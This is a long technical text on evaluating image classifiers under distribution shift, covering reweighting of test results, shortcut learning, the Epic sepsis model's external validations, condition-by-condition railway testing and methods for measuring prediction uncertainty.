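Label shift can make two careful testers disagree about a classifier's accuracy. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a supplier who promises that a classifier will tell dogs from cats in Germany with 90% accuracy. The classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% and passes it, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86% and fails it. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the correct figure is 90.7%.

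Concept shift is more serious because it makes some of the old labels wrong. Recalculating from the old results cannot correct this, so someone has to relabel the data.

### Reweighting old test results

Suppose the crossing's classifier has an error rate of 1% by day and 8% at night. If 10% of the pictures are taken at night, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. In midwinter, when 40% are taken at night, it is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 8% = 3.8%. The classifier is the same, and the team can calculate the new figure without a new test.

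The general method is importance weighting. Each test input gets a weight equal to its probability under the new profile divided by its probability under the old one:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Ĝ_new = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

Suppose a test has 900 day pictures with 9 errors and 100 night pictures with 8 errors. For the midwinter profile, each day picture gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and each night picture a weight of 0.4/0.1, or 4. The weighted errors come to 6 + 32 = 38 in 1,000, which is 3.8% again.

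The new estimate is less certain than the old one. Reweighting reduces the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², to 500, half the size of the test set. Most of the estimate now depends on 100 night pictures. The 95% upper bound on the night error rate is about 14%, so night errors alone could add 5.6 percentage points to the total.

Importance weighting fails for conditions that the test left out. If no test picture shows snow, p_old is zero for snow and the weight is undefined. Having only a few examples of a condition is hardly better. If one of 1,000 test pictures shows snow and the new profile has 5% snow, that picture has a weight of 50, and the estimated error changes by 5 percentage points depending on whether the classifier got it right.

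The calculation also assumes that the error within each group stays the same. If the 8% was measured at a crossing with street lamps, it may be far too low for one without them. Wiesbrock proposes splitting the conditions until the failure rate is likely to be equal within each group, but concedes that engineers can hardly do this systematically. Splitting the conditions further also leaves fewer tests in each group.

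For label shift, the weights depend on the class instead of the input, and the team can sometimes estimate the new class shares without labels. If a share q of the new pictures triggers an alarm, then q = πd + (1 − π)f, where π is the share of obstructions, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (d − f)

With d = 0.9 and f = 0.02 from the crossing's test, an alarm rate of 3.76% implies that 2% of the pictures show obstructions. But if the false positive rate f is 3% at the new site, only about 0.9% do. When obstructions are rare, a small change in the false positive rate can be mistaken for a large change in how often they occur.

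### What theory can guarantee

The best-known bound for changed conditions comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier h from a family of classifiers,

G_new(h) ≤ G_old(h) + D + λ

- G_old(h) is the error under the old conditions, which an ordinary test estimates.
- D measures how differently the family behaves under the two sets of conditions. For any two classifiers in the family, take the share of inputs on which they disagree under the old conditions and the share under the new ones. D is the largest gap between these shares that any pair produces. The team can estimate it without labels.
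- λ is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single classifier in the family can reach. Estimating it requires labels from the new conditions.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. Whenever h is wrong under the new conditions, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so G_new(h) is at most G_new(h*) plus their rate of disagreement under those conditions. That rate is at most D higher than their rate of disagreement under the old conditions. They can disagree under the old conditions only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most G_old(h) + G_old(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

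With an old error of 2%, a D of 10% and a λ of 1%, the new error is at most 13%. But for neural networks, D is often close to 100%. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to identify which hospital system had taken a chest X-ray. It correctly identified 99.95% of the X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. This network and a classifier that always answers "Mount Sinai" disagree on nearly all NIH X-rays and almost no Mount Sinai X-rays, so D is at least 99.9%. The bound therefore allows almost any error when a classifier moves between these hospitals, although classifiers trained at one did considerably better than chance at the other.

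A sharper formula would still need an assumption. Suppose the crossing's classifier was trained without snowy pictures, and imagine two railways with the same pictures and true classes, except that every snowy picture has the opposite true class on the second railway. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of snowy pictures on the first railway, it is wrong on 90% of them on the second. The team has labels only from before the snow, so its data are identical in both cases. A guarantee that holds on both railways therefore can't promise an error below 50% in snow.

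The second railway is absurd only because people know that snow doesn't turn a lorry into an empty track, and they didn't learn this from the data. Every guarantee about new conditions depends on a similar assumption linking them to the old ones. A supplier should state that assumption so that an assessor can challenge it.

### Shortcuts

A classifier may rely on a shortcut feature, one that predicts the class in the training data but has no causal connection with it. Held-out data from the same source contain the same shortcut, so relying on it raises the test score too.

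Zech and colleagues measured this effect in networks trained to detect signs of pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Their main measure was the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

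The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. The network reached 0.931 on that set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so the combined figure depended heavily on telling the hospitals apart. The network did about as well in Indiana as within Mount Sinai, which suggests that the ordinary test result was misleading, rather than the Indiana one.

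To check this explanation, they trained networks on samples that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
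| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital of origin predicted the diagnosis, the better the network performed on images from the hospitals it was trained on. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are imprecise, but for each of the four unbalanced samples, performance at the training hospitals differed significantly from performance at Indiana.

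Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't solve the problem. Another network separated Mount Sinai's ward pictures from its emergency department pictures without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which Zech and colleagues discovered only by looking through the pictures. If a team anticipates a shortcut, it can collect training data in which that feature no longer predicts the class, as the National Academies suggest. Testing on data from an unrelated site can expose shortcuts that nobody anticipated.

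A single institution's data can also change over time. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a classifier for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It reached an AUC of 0.76 on data from the first year of the pandemic but 0.67 on a second dataset that came from the same institution and ran almost a year longer.

### Underspecification and poorly served groups

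Training often leaves open which features a network will use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same image classifier many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks had almost the same accuracy on the ordinary test set, but their accuracy differed much more on deliberately degraded images. Networks that grade eye disease likewise differed in accuracy on pictures from a camera type missing from the training data.

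At the crossing, one network might recognise a lorry by its outline and another by its shadow. Both could have a 2% error rate on a test from sunny weeks, and the difference would show only in an overcast week. This is another reason to retest a network after retraining, even if the data, code and settings are the same. Training several copies and comparing them under each condition also shows where the training data did not determine the behaviour.

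Poorly served groups are a separate problem because the test set may already include them, but their higher error rate disappears in the average. Wiesbrock gives the example of a detector that should miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. Suppose it misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit. But the detector misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often and exceeds the limit for them. As with dangerous classes, the limit has to apply to each group separately, and each group needs a test with its own profile. However, testing alone couldn't verify a limit this strict.

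### Rebuilt and relocated test sets

A classifier's accuracy can fall even on a new test set built in the same way as the original. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure used to build ImageNet's validation set. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired workers on the same platform to check the labels. Every classifier they tested was less accurate on the new set, generally by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

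Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes of the drop in accuracy on the new test set. Chance in sampling 10,000 photographs accounts for about one percentage point either way, which was too little to explain the drop. If researchers had tuned their models to the old test set over the years, the newest models should have lost the most. But each extra point of accuracy on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The remaining explanation was a difference between the two sets of photographs. When Recht and colleagues chose only the easiest candidates for the new set, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

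The drop may partly reflect how the photographs were matched, which was by the share of workers who agreed that a photograph showed its class. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that this share can't be measured exactly, so matching on the measured values can introduce a bias. Some photographs score well by luck and are harder than their scores suggest. This gives assessors evidence that small decisions about which photographs to keep can change a measured error by several points.

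Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that SigLIP 2, a recent image model, scores 89.1% on the original set and 81.6% on the rebuilt one when a simple classifier is trained on top of it. The second score is about three points above the 78.7% that the 2019 trend line predicts, but the model's error still grows by a similar factor. The error of the best model in 2019 rose from 17.1% to 27.8%, a factor of 1.6, and SigLIP 2's rises from 10.9% to 18.4%, a factor of 1.7. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, SigLIP 2's accuracy is 71.8%.

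Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) built the WILDS benchmark from ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. In one, networks detect tumours in small patches of tissue slides. The standard network, trained on patches from three hospitals, was right on about 93% of held-out patches from the same slides but only about 70% of patches from another hospital. Accuracy at the other hospital also varied by around 6 points between training runs, a clear case of underspecification. In another dataset, networks classify land use in satellite images taken in later years than the training images. Average accuracy was about 53%, but in Africa, the worst region, it was about 32%. These figures show how badly an ordinary test can mislead, but they describe baseline networks from 2021 and don't measure how current models perform.

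### A sepsis model at other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals use a model from the medical records company Epic to predict it. Epic developed the first version on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12%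 of its alarms were correct, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

Part of the disagreement was about what counted as sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. This is concept shift between the developer's test and the hospital's needs, and no amount of data with billing labels would have revealed it. The patients also mattered, with the AUC ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several outside validations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

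In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust to its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. The new version performed better than the old one at every site, but its results still varied widely.

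| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases that begin in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The AUC measures only how well the scores rank patients, so it doesn't show that a score of 20 means something different in Michigan and at Emory. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of cases. The last row could partly explain why the AUCs vary, since sepsis that begins after admission is harder to predict. But with only four sites, Wong and colleagues could not separate this effect from other differences between the hospitals.

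The validation also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count by then, because the model gives no reliable score without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers the share of cases caught from 60% to about 42%. Use of the model could also have affected the labels. The study counts a case as sepsis only if doctors ordered antibiotics and cultures, and an alarm may prompt them to do so, which would make some false alarms look correct. The researchers found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

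### Testing condition by condition

An assessor can't wait for published results from four hospitals, but can ask for the same kind of breakdown before release. Wiesbrock describes a railway procedure that starts with the operating conditions rather than the data the team already has.

1. List the conditions. Wiesbrock uses an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur and their properties, such as types of line, signals, weather and road crossings.
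2. Model how often each combination of conditions occurs, and agree the model with the future operator.
3. Draw random combinations from the model, then find or simulate pictures that match them.
4. Calculate the error and its upper bound, both overall and for each condition that matters.

The second step is impractical to do by hand, because ten properties with four values each give more than a million combinations. Engineers therefore specify only how often each value occurs on its own, plus simple rules for how the properties depend on each other, for example that high-speed lines have gentler curves. Algorithms then calculate the probabilities of the combinations. The rules can change these probabilities substantially. If fog and dawn each account for 5% of the time and are independent, foggy dawns make up 0.25%. If 60% of fog occurs at dawn, they make up 3%, twelve times as much.

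Random draws from the model will contain few snowy nights, so the team should test extra ones and weight the results by the agreed profile. A report for the crossing might then look like this:

| Condition | Share of use | Tests | Errors | Error rate | Upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 58% | 500 | 4 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Dry night | 36% | 500 | 30 | 6% | 8.1% |
| Fog | 5% | 200 | 10 | 5% | 8.3% |
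| Snow at night | 1% | 100 | 25 | 25% | 33% |
| **Weighted average** | | | | **3.1%** | |

Snow at night adds only 0.25 points to the average, but its row gives the railway a reason to slow trains on snowy nights.

The condition with the highest measured error needs enough tests for that result to be credible. If a team splits its data into 50 conditions with 20 tests each, and the true error is 2% in all of them, about three conditions will show an error of 10% or more by chance. Wiesbrock's simplest formula for the number of tests is also unsafe for rare failures. It multiplies by the observed failure rate, so after a run with no failures, the required number of tests comes out as zero. The Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't have this flaw.

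There is still little evidence for the procedure as a whole. The AI-LOK research project built a rudimentary model of this kind and used it to generate simulated tests for a railway object detector, but Wiesbrock leaves a detailed comparison with conventional methods to future work. The team can check simulated pictures by simulating conditions for which it also has real pictures and comparing the error rates, although similar error rates in daylight don't prove that the simulated snow is realistic. A condition that nobody listed has no row in the table, and only monitoring in use can reveal it.

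The shares in the table are estimates too. The National Academies recommend that benchmarks for safety-critical learning specify a range of probabilities for each scenario, and that the risk stay below the limit across the whole range. If snowy nights made up between 1% and 10% of use at the crossing, in place of dry nights, the average error would be between 3.1% and 4.8%. The railway should compare the higher figure with its limit.

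## Measuring the uncertainty of a single prediction

Testing a classifier separately under each condition gives a single error rate for all pictures taken in, for example, snow at night. A system acting on a single picture needs a measure of uncertainty for that picture, which should be high if the picture is ambiguous or unlike the training data. The confidence score is convenient because the classifier already computes it, but it can be high even for pictures that resemble nothing in the training set. Most alternatives run several networks, or several versions of one network, and measure how much their answers differ.

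### What the confidence score leaves out

The last layer of a neural network gives each class a raw score z, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

With two classes, the confidence score depends only on the difference between the raw scores. A difference of 3.5 gives a confidence score of 0.97. Training adjusts these differences for the pictures in the training set, but it does not force the difference to be small for other kinds of pictures.

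Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a very common type of network the confidence score approaches 1 far from the data. ReLU networks consist of units that pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input. The proof follows an input x as all its values grow by a factor a:

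1. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some value of a the input stays in one region for good.
2. In that region, each raw score is a constant plus a multiple of a. The lead of the highest score over the others therefore grows in proportion to a, unless two classes have exactly the same linear function apart from the constant.
3. Softmax turns an ever-growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

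If the lead is 3.5a, the confidence score is 0.97 at a = 1, 0.999 at a = 2 and 0.99997 at a = 3. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine the exception in the second step occurring in a normally trained network. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't help because the lead still grows without limit.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and so can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. It is more relevant to a classifier that works on laboratory values or sensor readings, where a fault could produce a number a thousand times too large. For images, it shows only that the confidence score has no built-in tendency to fall as inputs become less like the training data.

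A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its scores from the input's similarity to the training examples, so it gives every class nearly the same probability when the input is far from all of them. Hein and colleagues tried to make ReLU networks do the same by training them to give every class equal probability on images of noise. The networks remained confident about images very close to the noise, so the researchers searched near each noise image for the one that produced the highest confidence and trained on that instead. This lowered confidence on noise and on images unrelated to the original task, while the error rate on that task stayed similar. A railway would still have to test the network on objects such as a fallen wind-turbine blade, which doesn't look like noise.

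### Splitting uncertainty in two

Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ p_k · log₂ p_k

Entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability, and 1 bit if two classes have half each. Scores of 0.97 and 0.03 give 0.19 bits. For a single two-class network, entropy ranks pictures in the same order as the confidence score, so it adds no information.

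With several networks that all fit the training data, entropy becomes more useful. Write p_m for the probabilities from network m, and p̄ for their average. The total uncertainty, H(p̄), then splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = average of H(p_m) + mutual information

The average entropy of the individual networks represents aleatoric uncertainty, since it remains even if the networks agree. The mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty, and is the average reduction in uncertainty about the class from learning which network was right. Engineers calculate it by subtracting the average entropy from the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction.

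| Probability of "obstructed" from two networks | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.03 and 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

The first four rows have the same average, 0.5, and the same total, but the networks disagree by different amounts. In the last row, both networks are confident that the track is clear. Even if the picture shows a turbine blade and both are wrong, the epistemic uncertainty is zero, because the formula only detects ignorance that makes the networks disagree.

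Another weakness of the split is that a large aleatoric part limits the size of the epistemic part. With two classes, the total can't exceed 1 bit, so if the aleatoric part is 1 bit, the epistemic part must be zero. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a major limitation. Suppose a team follows Hein's method and trains five networks to answer 50/50 on unfamiliar pictures. If the training works, all five will answer 50/50, and the formula will attribute their uncertainty to noise in the data, even though it comes from the pictures being unfamiliar.

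The second row shows a milder form of the same problem. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note that mutual information stays low when networks disagree but none is confident. One alternative is to average the Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of networks. This is more sensitive to disagreement but has no upper limit. If one network gives an obstruction a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.001, the divergence of the second from the first is 4.0 bits. Lowering 0.001 to 0.000001 raises it to 9.0 bits, although both values mean "almost certainly clear". The mutual information is 0.31 bits in both cases. A version based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit and avoids this instability, but Gillis and Trappenberg don't claim that it detects unfamiliar inputs best. Which measure does so depends on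 the networks and the kind of shift.

### Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles

All these measures need several networks to compare. A Bayesian neural network supplies them by treating the weights as uncertain:

1. Choose a prior, a probability distribution over the weights, before training.
2. Use Bayes' rule to find the posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the training labels well.
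3. Draw several sets of weights from the posterior, and run the picture through the network with each set.
4. Average the resulting probabilities and calculate their entropy and mutual information.

The second step can be done exactly only for the simplest networks. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often a separate normal distribution for each weight. This doubles the number of values to learn, since each weight has a mean and a spread. Markov chain Monte Carlo instead moves through the possible weights and collects samples. It approximates the posterior more accurately but takes so much computation that researchers use it mainly as a reference.

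Variational inference usually covers only small variations on a single solution. At the crossing, an approximation centred on a network that recognises lorries by their outline would include many slightly different networks that also use outlines, but none that relies on shadows. It would therefore underestimate the uncertainty on an overcast day.

Monte Carlo dropout is easier to set up because many networks already use dropout during training. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. If engineers leave it on after training, each pass through the network gives a slightly different output, and the spread over 30 or 50 passes measures the uncertainty. The passes all come from one trained network, so their outputs also tend to be too similar far from the training data. The measured uncertainty depends directly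 on the share of units switched off, which engineers normally choose for other reasons.

A deep ensemble is a group of networks, usually five, trained separately from different random starting weights. Separate training runs often reach different solutions, such as the outline and the shadow network. The differences between seeds that D'Amour and colleagues found troubling are useful here, because they show where the training data did not determine the answer. In the comparisons that Gillis and Trappenberg reviewed, ensembles consistently outperformed approximate Bayesian methods, although the advantage narrows once engineers correct the individual networks' confidence scores.

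An ensemble doesn't capture all epistemic uncertainty, because its members all learn from the same sample of training pictures, and a different sample would have produced different networks. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, separated the effect of the sample from that of randomness in training by comparing ensembles with the bootstrap, which also resamples the training data before each run. In their experiments, randomness in training made up most of the epistemic uncertainty, which helps to explain why ensembles work well. But resampling can't add a condition that the team never photographed. If every network learns the same shortcut, such as the link between hospital and pneumonia that Zech and colleagues found, they will all make the same mistake without disagreeing.

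Attempts to make ensembles use fewer computing resources often remove the differences between members that make ensembles useful. In BatchEnsemble, for example, all members share one large set of weights, and each has a small adjustment of its own. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, later work found that the members gave nearly identical answers and detected unfamiliar inputs poorly.

### Evidential networks

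An evidential network needs only one forward pass. It outputs a distribution over the possible class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution with one positive parameter α_k for each class k. The predicted probability of class k is α_k/Σα, and the sum Σα measures how much evidence there is.

Parameters of (1, 1) give both classes a probability of 0.5, with every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Parameters of (50, 50) also give 0.5, but the distribution lies almost entirely between 0.4 and 0.6. The first case corresponds to the unknown coin and the second to the fair coin, but a softmax score would be 0.5 for both.

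It is unclear how a network could learn the difference. Each training picture has one label, and the probability the network assigns to it depends only on the ratio α_k/Σα. Both (1, 1) and (50, 50) give a probability of one half, so the labels alone do not favour either. The amount of evidence therefore depends on the exact form of the loss function and on any penalty the designers add to it. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Courtroom Analogy*, cite several papers from 2022 to 2024 that question whether epistemic uncertainty learned in this way is meaningful. The known weaknesses listed by Gillis and Trappenberg also include sensitivity to the penalty, an evidence scale that is hard to calibrate, and overconfidence far from the training data.

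Some variants add information that the labels lack. Prior networks train on examples of unfamiliar inputs, so they work to the extent that those examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system later receives. Posterior networks estimate how densely the training data fill the region around an input, and reduce the evidence where data are sparse. Yoon and Kim's network produces one Dirichlet distribution per class and then combines them. This splits epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty within each distribution and disagreement between distributions, and they report leading results on a range of benchmarks. But the network still learns from one label per picture, so the richer output doesn't by itself answer the objection.

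### Measuring distance from the training data

Distance-based methods use the features that a network computes just before its last layer. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), for example, works in four steps:

1. Train one network, with a constraint on its layers that stops very different pictures from ending up with nearly the same features.
2. Run the training pictures through it and fit a normal distribution to the features of each class.
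3. For a new picture, calculate how likely its features are under these distributions. A low value signals epistemic uncertainty.
4. Use the entropy of the softmax output as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

Related methods measure the distance to the centre of each class, or replace the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. All of these methods compare the picture directly with the training data, so they avoid the problem of networks that confidently agree. They fail if the features omit whatever makes the picture unusual. For example, a network that detects only wheels and headlights might give a turbine blade the same features as an empty track. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a study that found that the reliability of these methods depends on the choice of architecture and training.

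The survey's ratings of how well each approach detects unfamiliar inputs are relative. "High" means comparable to a deep ensemble, and "medium" means clearly better than the confidence score but worse than an ensemble.

| Method | Training cost | Passes per picture | Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bayesian network (variational)** | About double | Many, e.g. 30 | Medium | Covers variations on one solution only |
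| **Monte Carlo dropout** | Single | Many, e.g. 30 | Medium | Passes agree too much |
| **Deep ensemble** | One run per member, usually 5 | One per member | High | Members share a mistake |
| **Evidential network** | Single | 1 | Medium to high | Evidence depends on the loss and penalty |
| **Distance-based (DDU and similar)** | Single | 1 | High | Features omit what is unusual |

For a camera that supplies ten pictures a second, 30 dropout passes per picture require 300 runs of the network per second, and an ensemble of five requires 50. The ratings are rough because they combine studies with different networks and datasets. The "high" rating for distance-based methods is based mainly on the paper that introduced DDU, so it is less reliable than the rating for ensembles, which several independent comparisons support.

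An uncertainty measure can also compare well with others and still perform poorly. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) tested whether small Bayesian networks trained on pictures of clothing could separate clothing from handwritten Japanese characters. The AUC was only 0.67 for the confidence score and 0.72 for mutual information, although people can easily tell clothing from characters. Larger networks may do better, but a supplier should report figures like these for the unfamiliar inputs that matter in its own application.

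### Whether the two kinds can be separated in practice

Distinguishing epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is useful if it leads to different actions. In an example from De Jong and colleagues, a person may be able to identify an object that is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the network. If something hides the object completely, a person can't identify it either, and the system needs a new picture. At the crossing, high epistemic uncertainty would be a reason to call the operator, and high aleatoric uncertainty would be a reason to use radar.

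Mucsányi and colleagues had cast doubt on this in 2024. De Jong and colleagues report that the earlier study found a strong correlation between the two estimates across images, at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 on ImageNet, which suggested that both mostly measured the same thing.

De Jong and colleagues reply that a correlation between the two estimates is weak evidence that they fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Foggy pictures may be both ambiguous and rare in the training data, in which case even two perfect measures would rise together. They propose a stricter test, in which each estimate should increase when the uncertainty it is meant to measure increases (consistency) and stay the same when only the other kind changes (orthogonality). Consistency alone isn't enough, because total uncertainty increases with both kinds and would pass both consistency tests without separating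 them.

To test orthogonality, they changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. In the first experiment, they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should reduce epistemic uncertainty as the amount of data grows and leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. In the second, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should mainly increase aleatoric uncertainty. They used two image datasets, a table of wine measurements and a set of brain signals. They also used four methods of producing several predictions, including dropout and ensembles of ten.

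| What changed | Epistemic estimate (mutual information) | Aleatoric estimate (average entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| More training data | Fell, as it should | Usually rose, but should have stayed the same |
| More shuffled labels | Stayed fairly stable, as it should | Rose, as it should |

Mutual information therefore worked reasonably well, but the aleatoric estimate also depended on the amount of data, and its correlation with the true epistemic uncertainty was about 0.6. An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet showed the same pattern. Another way of splitting the uncertainty, which has the network predict a variance for its raw scores, failed for both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

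The second experiment is a slightly unfair test of epistemic measures, because noisy labels also make it harder to learn the true probabilities. With 100 examples, the standard error of an estimated rate is 1 percentage point if the true rate is 1%, but 4.6 points if it is 30%. A perfect epistemic measure should therefore rise a little as the labels get noisier.

Toure and Stephens also added noise to labels, then divided the percentage change in the epistemic estimate by the percentage change in the aleatoric one. A ratio of 0 means that the noise affected only the aleatoric estimate. When they trained a Bayesian network from start to finish on CIFAR-10, the ratio for mutual information was at most 0.04. When they added a Bayesian last layer to an already trained network and kept the rest fixed, it was between 0.74 and 1.83. They conclude that the way a network is trained may explain much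 of the correlation that Mucsányi and colleagues found. But the two set-ups also used different network architectures, so training may not account for the whole difference. De Jong and colleagues likewise found that networks adapted from an earlier task behaved differently from networks trained from scratch.

These results are compatible. Both studies found that mutual information can be fairly insensitive to label noise, and the aleatoric estimate failed when the amount of training data was varied, which Toure and Stephens did not do. An assessor should be especially wary of low aleatoric estimates for conditions with little training data, since the lack of data may have lowered them. The evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated is weakest for the many teams that start from a pretrained network because they have few pictures of their own. Such a team can repeat both experiments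 on its own classifier, which would take several training runs.

### Which classes the uncertainty concerns

Even an accurate epistemic estimate doesn't show whether the networks disagree about something dangerous. Suppose the crossing's classifier has three classes, "clear", "litter" and "person", and two networks give these probabilities:

| | Network 1 (clear, litter, person) | Network 2 (clear, litter, person) |
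|---|---|---|
| **Picture A** | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 |
| **Picture B** | 0.80, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.60, 0.05, 0.35 |

The mutual information is 0.028 nats for both pictures, but only in picture B do the networks disagree about a person. Toure and Stephens divide the mutual information among the classes. They approximate the entropy of each network's output by a quadratic curve around the average probabilities μ_k. The linear terms cancel, because deviations from an average add up to zero, and the curvature of entropy for class k is −1/μ_k. The mutual information is then approximately the sum of one term per class:

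C_k = Var(p_k) / (2μ_k)

In picture A, "clear" contributes 0.007, "litter" 0.020 and "person" nothing. In picture B, the contributions of "litter" and "person" are swapped. Both sums are 0.027, close to the exact value.

Dividing by μ_k matters for rare classes. The variance of a probability can't exceed μ_k(1 − μ_k), so it stays below 0.01 for a class with an average probability of 1%, however strongly the networks disagree, while C_k can still reach almost 0.5.

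Toure and Stephens tested the measure on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, using 39,970 photographs of the retina in four grades of severity, two of which require treatment. They set aside the 20% of test photographs with the highest uncertainty and counted how many of the remaining serious cases the classifier had graded as safe.

| Measure of uncertainty | Serious cases graded as safe |
|---|---|
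| Confidence score | 43.9% |
| Variance, summed over the serious grades | 40.9% |
| Mutual information | 33.9% |
| Largest C_k among the serious grades | 30.2% |

The per-class measure did best, but the classifier still missed 30% of serious cases after setting aside a fifth of the pictures, which is far from safe. The ranking also depended on the method. With Monte Carlo dropout, C_k had almost no advantage over mutual information when averaged over all possible shares of pictures set aside. A related measure, which counts only cases where probability moves back and forth between a safe and a serious grade, did much better than either with this method.

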